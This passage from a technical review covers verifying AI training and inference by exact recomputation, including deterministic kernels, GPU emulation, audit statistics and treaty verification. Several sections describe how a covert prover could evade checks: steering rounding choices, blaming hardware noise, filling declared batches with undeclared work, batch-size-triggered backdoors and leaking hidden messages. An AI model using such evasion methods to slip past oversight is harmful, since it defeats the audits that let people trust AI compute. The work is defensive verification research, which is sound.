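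Auditors used almost none of the rounding log, correcting only about 20 to 25 numbers per step out of tens or hundreds of millions of entries. The chance that a rounding boundary falls between two results is the difference between them divided by the spacing of the rounded values. Keeping one fewer binary digit doubles the spacing and should halve the number of corrections. In the forward pass of ResNet-50, the average number of corrections fell from 15 to 6, 3, 3 and 0 as Srivastava and colleagues removed one digit at a time. With five fewer digits than float32, neither model needed any corrections, and accuracy didn't change. But a longer run could still land on a boundary, so coarse rounding without a log makes a mismatch rare but not impossible.

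The log also gives the trainer some control. A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU could find n places where the auditor's result is close to a boundary and choose among up to 2ⁿ models that would all pass. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a narrow choice, because every one of those models comes from the agreed data and settings. They also found that models trained on different GPUs differ less than models trained on the same examples in a different order. At 25 places per step, though, the ResNet-50 run has about two million. Each choice moves one number by a single float32 rounding step, and nobody has tested whether a trainer could combine these choices to make a harmful change. The auditor should at least check that its own result is near a boundary before following the log, or the trainer could move any number by one step.

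### Fixing the order of operations

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) object in *Verde* that errors aren't guaranteed to stay in the extra digits of float64, and that many models now run in 16-bit formats to save memory. Their library, RepOps, needs no log because it performs the operations in the same order on every device. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and RepOps adds its terms from first to last. The GPU can still compute many entries at once because they don't depend on each other.

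This leaves some of the GPU's parallel units idle. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than the standard PyTorch software, with both in float32 on a single GPU.

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% | 374% |
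| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Small models perform poorly partly because their small matrices leave less work to run in parallel. Llama also ran much better on the A100, which has more memory than the T4.

Disputes are simple to settle when honest results agree exactly. In Verde, a client gives the same job to two or more providers, who hash the training state at intervals. If their final hashes differ, a referee finds the first training step where they disagree, then the first operator within that step, and recomputes only that operator. At most one of the two answers can be right, so the client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. TAO, by contrast, needs an honest majority on a committee to enforce its narrow empirical thresholds.

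In September 2026, a team that included several of the same researchers released a language model trained entirely this way. They trained its 1.6 billion weights in about 28 days on 48 H100 GPUs in six servers (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). They had to standardize many details besides the order of sums. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, and others round twice, so the new version of RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the other chips have to do the same. The software also computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and it fixes the order of the training data and of the sums across GPUs. An auditor can replay any training step on one NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor.

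The released model did its matrix multiplications in int8, and training it was about five times slower than with optimised PyTorch in bfloat16 on the same six servers. On one server, training was 6.8 times slower with int8 and 12.2 times slower with a bfloat16 version of RepOps. Integer sums come out the same in any order, which is probably why int8 could use the GPU's fast matrix units and the bfloat16 version was so much slower. Because of the slowdown and a limited budget, the model was trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scored lower on standard tests.

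Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues ask many volunteers to check a few steps each. Each step starts from the exact state in which the previous one ended, so the volunteers' checks combine into a check of the whole run. They wouldn't combine this way under a tolerance, because of drift between checkpoints. Any step that nobody replays remains unverified.

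Another option is to run the trained model entirely in integers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that does this and produces the same bits on CPUs and GPUs. Besides avoiding floating point, the machines must use the same integer widths, rounding and overflow rules, and order of shifts and sums. The integer version matches the original model's numbers only within a tolerance, so the prover and verifier must agree to treat it as the official model.

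### Batch-invariant kernels

A narrower fix deals only with batch size, which can change the order in which a GPU's kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation) add numbers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published kernels in September 2025 that keep the same order at any batch size. With these kernels, Qwen3-8B gave the same output in all 1,000 runs.

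Published figures for the slowdown vary. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the first version reduced the server's throughput by 61.5%, and the team behind SGLang, a program for serving language models, later cut the loss to about 34%. Cankaya puts the slowdown from the Thinking Machines kernels at about 20% and cites a report in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for similar kernels in its V4 models. Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* that such kernels slow down every request, including those for which nobody needs a reproducible answer.

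Batch-invariant kernels don't make an A100 and an H100 produce identical results, because the two chips add numbers differently in hardware. To reproduce results exactly, the verifier needs the same type of chip or a way to emulate it.

### Imitating a GPU on a CPU

In Hawkeye, Badash and colleagues worked out the arithmetic of NVIDIA's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices in 16-by-16 tiles. Each entry of a tile adds 16 products to a running total. To find out which numbers the chip adds first, they filled some of the positions with huge values that cancel and the rest with tiny ones. If the chip sums the huge values separately, they cancel before the tiny ones are added, and the tiny ones remain in the result. Otherwise the tiny ones are lost to rounding, like the 1 added to 100,000,000 in the example of float32 sums.

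Chips of the A100's generation turned out to add the first eight products to the running total and then the other eight. The H100's generation adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit. Further tests showed that both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

The resulting simulator matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random tiles. The work covers three GPU generations and the float16, bfloat16 and 8-bit formats. The prover doesn't have to change anything, and the verifier only has to know which GPU the prover used. However, simulating one multiplication of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, and Badash and colleagues left whole models to future work.

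In June 2026, Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an emulator for a whole language model, Qwen3-4B. Besides matrix multiplication, it reproduces NVIDIA chips' approximations of exponentials and square roots, in one case with a 4-gigabyte table of the chip's output for every possible input. It also merges certain operations as the compiler does.

Language models alternate between attention blocks and feed-forward blocks, and the feed-forward blocks process each token separately. The emulator matched every intermediate number in the feed-forward block on four types of GPU. The attention block is harder to emulate, but the emulator matched all 71 million numbers compared in a run on an A100 with a 4,000-token text. It also matched the full model, with all 36 pairs of blocks, on texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

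These matches depend on identifying which kernels the GPU used. PyTorch normally relies on a closed NVIDIA library that picks kernels by rules Cankaya couldn't decipher, so the emulator looks them up in a catalogue built once for each GPU type. On an H100 with a 100-token text, the library picked a proprietary kernel that the emulator didn't cover, and 38% of the numbers in one step were wrong.

### What has to match

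The emulator is only needed when the verifier doesn't have the prover's type of GPU. With matching hardware, Cankaya got identical bits from vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used programs for running language models, without modifying them or switching on their deterministic modes. The prover only has to record:

- the GPU product
- the exact weights, in the number format the server used
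- how it split the model across GPUs
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the number of requests in each batch, at every step

Of these entries, usually only the batch size changes while a server runs, and logging it takes one integer per step. Errors in the other entries can matter a great deal. Switching between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of NVIDIA's software, for example, changed a model's activations by 1% to 5%.

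Atomic addition was the only source of true randomness found in the experiments. This instruction lets many threads add their partial results to the same number in memory, one at a time, in an order that depends on the chip's scheduling and differs between runs. Atomic addition occurred only in some kernels that unpack weights stored as integers. One compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave different results on repeated runs with one such kernel and identical results with another. Most current inference software no longer uses atomic addition.

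An exact check never misses tampering that changes the numbers it checks, and it raises no false alarms as long as the records are correct. An audit of 3,200 records therefore has the full 96% chance of exposing a prover who falsifies 0.1% of all records. Auditing 32,000 records would give the same chance if only 0.01% were false.

Cankaya estimates the computation needed for such an audit, assuming a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and requests that average 6,000 tokens. Recomputing 3,200 requests takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which three large server CPUs could do in a day at ordinary speed. Imitating the GPU's order of additions would require at least ten times as many CPUs, or about 30. With ten times as many samples and much longer texts, the estimate rises to 275 CPUs without this imitation and nearly 3,000 with it.

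The factor of ten isn't a measurement. Hawkeye's simulator did fewer than 3 billion operations a second in the bfloat16 test, and at that speed the smaller audit would keep roughly 16,000 M4 Pro processors busy for a day. Badash and colleagues describe that speed as a baseline that they expect to improve. Until someone does, keeping one GPU of each type that the prover uses will be far cheaper for the verifier.

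### Taking away the excuse of noise

The argument from plausible deniability concerns what cryptographers call a covert adversary, who will cheat only if the chance of getting caught is low. A government that has signed an AI agreement might behave this way, since a public accusation would be damaging. Such a prover cares less about whether the verifier notices a difference than about whether the verifier can show that it was deliberate.

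Suppose, as before, that a tight tolerance wrongly rejects one honest record in 1,000, or about three in 3,200 checks. A prover who also falsifies one record in 1,000 will have about six failures, assuming the check catches every false record it sees. If honest failures are independent, an honest prover will have six or more about 10% of the time, so a cheating prover can blame chance. With an exact check, an honest prover has no failures, so a single failure shows that something in the prover's declaration was false.

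With a tight tolerance, a prover still can't excuse large changes as hardware differences. Cankaya tested this with a prover on one type of GPU and a verifier on another, and took the ratio of each undeclared change's effect to the ordinary difference between the chips. If the ratio is near 1, the prover can plausibly blame the hardware.

| Undeclared change | Ratio when reading a prompt | Ratio when generating text |
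|---|---|---|
| Different 4-bit compression format | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Different attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Different batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Different kernel for the same compressed weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Model split across 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | 0.90 | not measured |

With a tolerance just above the hardware noise, a verifier could challenge a prover over the first two rows but not the last three. A tighter tolerance would only make the verifier reject honest provers on other chips. The last three rows include the settings a prover would change to fit undeclared work onto a declared server.

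Pooling evidence over many answers, as the monitor of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues does, also makes it harder to blame mismatches on noise, because noise doesn't explain a mismatch rate far above that of trusted runs. This works against a prover who cheats steadily, but not against one who cheats once and so leaves no pattern.

Even with an exact check, a prover can blame a mismatch on an innocent mistake, such as recording the wrong batch size or failing to log a software update on half the servers. The verifier can test this excuse by asking for the corrected settings and running the computation again. If the prover is honest, the new run will match the original numbers in every bit. A prover who altered the activations would need to find permitted settings that happen to produce the same altered numbers, and such settings are very unlikely to exist.

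### When only an exact match will do

Where none of the following conditions holds, a tolerance may be enough.

If the prover supplied the model, it may have built it so that rounding decides how it behaves, as in the classifier whose accuracy collapsed when it processed images one at a time. A tolerance that allows for different setups accepts both behaviours. An exact check ties the prover to the setup it declared, but the numbers will still match if the prover truthfully declares the batch size that triggers the backdoor. The verifier therefore also has to choose the setup, or rerun some requests in a different one and compare the answers.

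The verifier also needs exact recomputation to rule out hidden messages completely, because a tolerance on sampled tokens leaves enough capacity to leak an encryption key.

Exact matches are also necessary when small differences carry over into later steps, either between checkpoints in training or between operators when computing an answer. The alternative is to recompute everything from the start, which loses the computation saved by checking small pieces.

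When a single token decides between nearly equal options, any positive tolerance also lets the prover pick that token and therefore the outcome.

Finally, the verifier needs an exact match if it compares hashes. Rounding the numbers before hashing them doesn't solve this. Suppose honest runs differ by 10⁻⁶ and both parties round to the nearest 10⁻³. Each number then has about a 0.1% chance of rounding differently on the two machines. For an activation vector of 4,096 numbers, the chance that every one rounds the same way is

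0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 1.7%

so honest hashes would almost never match. Without exact agreement, the prover has to store the numbers themselves or a compressed version of them. For the smaller GPT-2 model, Srivastava and colleagues calculate that storing the weights, as in proof-of-learning, would take 2.78 gigabytes per step, whereas a hash takes 32 bytes.

### The case for mixed hardware

Some developers of verification systems consider exact results necessary. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that settles disputes by comparing independent reruns of a language model, and argues that a single bit of drift would make honest and dishonest disagreements indistinguishable. That is true of systems that require identical outputs, but TAO shows that verification can work without exact results, because it settles disputes by checking against a numerical limit.

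Yao and colleagues argue against forcing different hardware to produce identical results, because they call accelerators "fundamentally nondeterministic by design". Forcing a match also means giving up the chip makers' fast libraries and rewriting many operations by hand. TAO's settings slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3% in float32, whereas RepOps nearly doubled the running time of a Llama model of the same size. A market where anyone can rent out a spare GPU would lose much of its capacity if every seller had to use slower software.

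Cankaya's results undercut part of this argument. Most inference on NVIDIA chips is already deterministic, so the prover can keep its fast libraries and record a few settings. The verifier then needs a matching GPU or an emulator. That seems manageable for a treaty between two states with a known list of chips, but it is much harder in an open market with dozens of chips from several makers. Cankaya tested only NVIDIA hardware, although other researchers have already described the arithmetic of some AMD chips. Tolerances also need updating, since new chips and libraries may produce differences that exceed the old thresholds.

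*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) raises a broader objection, calling bitwise determinism "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reliable behaviour. A model that always gives its most likely answer can look safe even if a substantial share of its other possible answers are unsafe. This is a good reason to test a model on many sampled answers, but not a reason to avoid exact verification, because a server can sample using a recorded random seed, as in DiFR, and the verifier can then reproduce each answer.

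Trustworthy AI doesn't always require determinism. A tolerance is adequate against a provider who wants to save money, and it works across many kinds of hardware. Determinism is necessary when the provider would pay to make a small, well-chosen change, or when the verifier has to prove an accusation to someone else.

### What an exact match leaves open

An exact match shows that the prover ran the declared computation, which may itself be harmful. If the prover committed to a poisoned model in advance, every answer will match, including those that use the backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues make a related point about training. Their audit can expose undisclosed training data. It doesn't remove biases in the disclosed data, but an auditor at least knows where to look for them.

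Random audits also still miss most rare false records, however exact each check is.

Training is harder to reproduce than inference. The emulator doesn't cover the backward pass, and some common kernels for that pass, including FlashAttention-3 on some H100 code paths, sum gradients with nondeterministic atomic additions. Deterministic versions exist, and according to Cankaya, leading developers already prefer them, partly because they make training more stable. But if a run used the atomic versions, the verifier can't reproduce it from the prover's records.

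Some properties of a workload don't affect its output, so recomputation can't check them. With batch-invariant kernels, the results are the same whether a server handles one request or 50 at a time, so a verifier can't use them to tell how much work the server did. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels that do depend on batch size, so that a false declaration would cause a mismatch. This would still miss some false declarations. With ordinary kernels, the batch size stopped affecting the results of processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Splitting a model's layers between GPUs, so that each GPU finishes its share before passing the results on, never changed the output. Changing the content of the other requests in a batch also had no effect, as long as their number and shape stayed the same. A prover could therefore declare a batch of eight, show the verifier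 one genuine request, and fill the other seven places with undeclared work. To prevent this, the prover has to record whole batches, and the verifier has to recompute every request in each batch it checks.

Recomputation also can't detect a program that the prover ran without recording it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the same institute, therefore combines recomputation with other safeguards, such as physically monitoring the data centre, accounting for how the machines use their resources, and wiping their memory.
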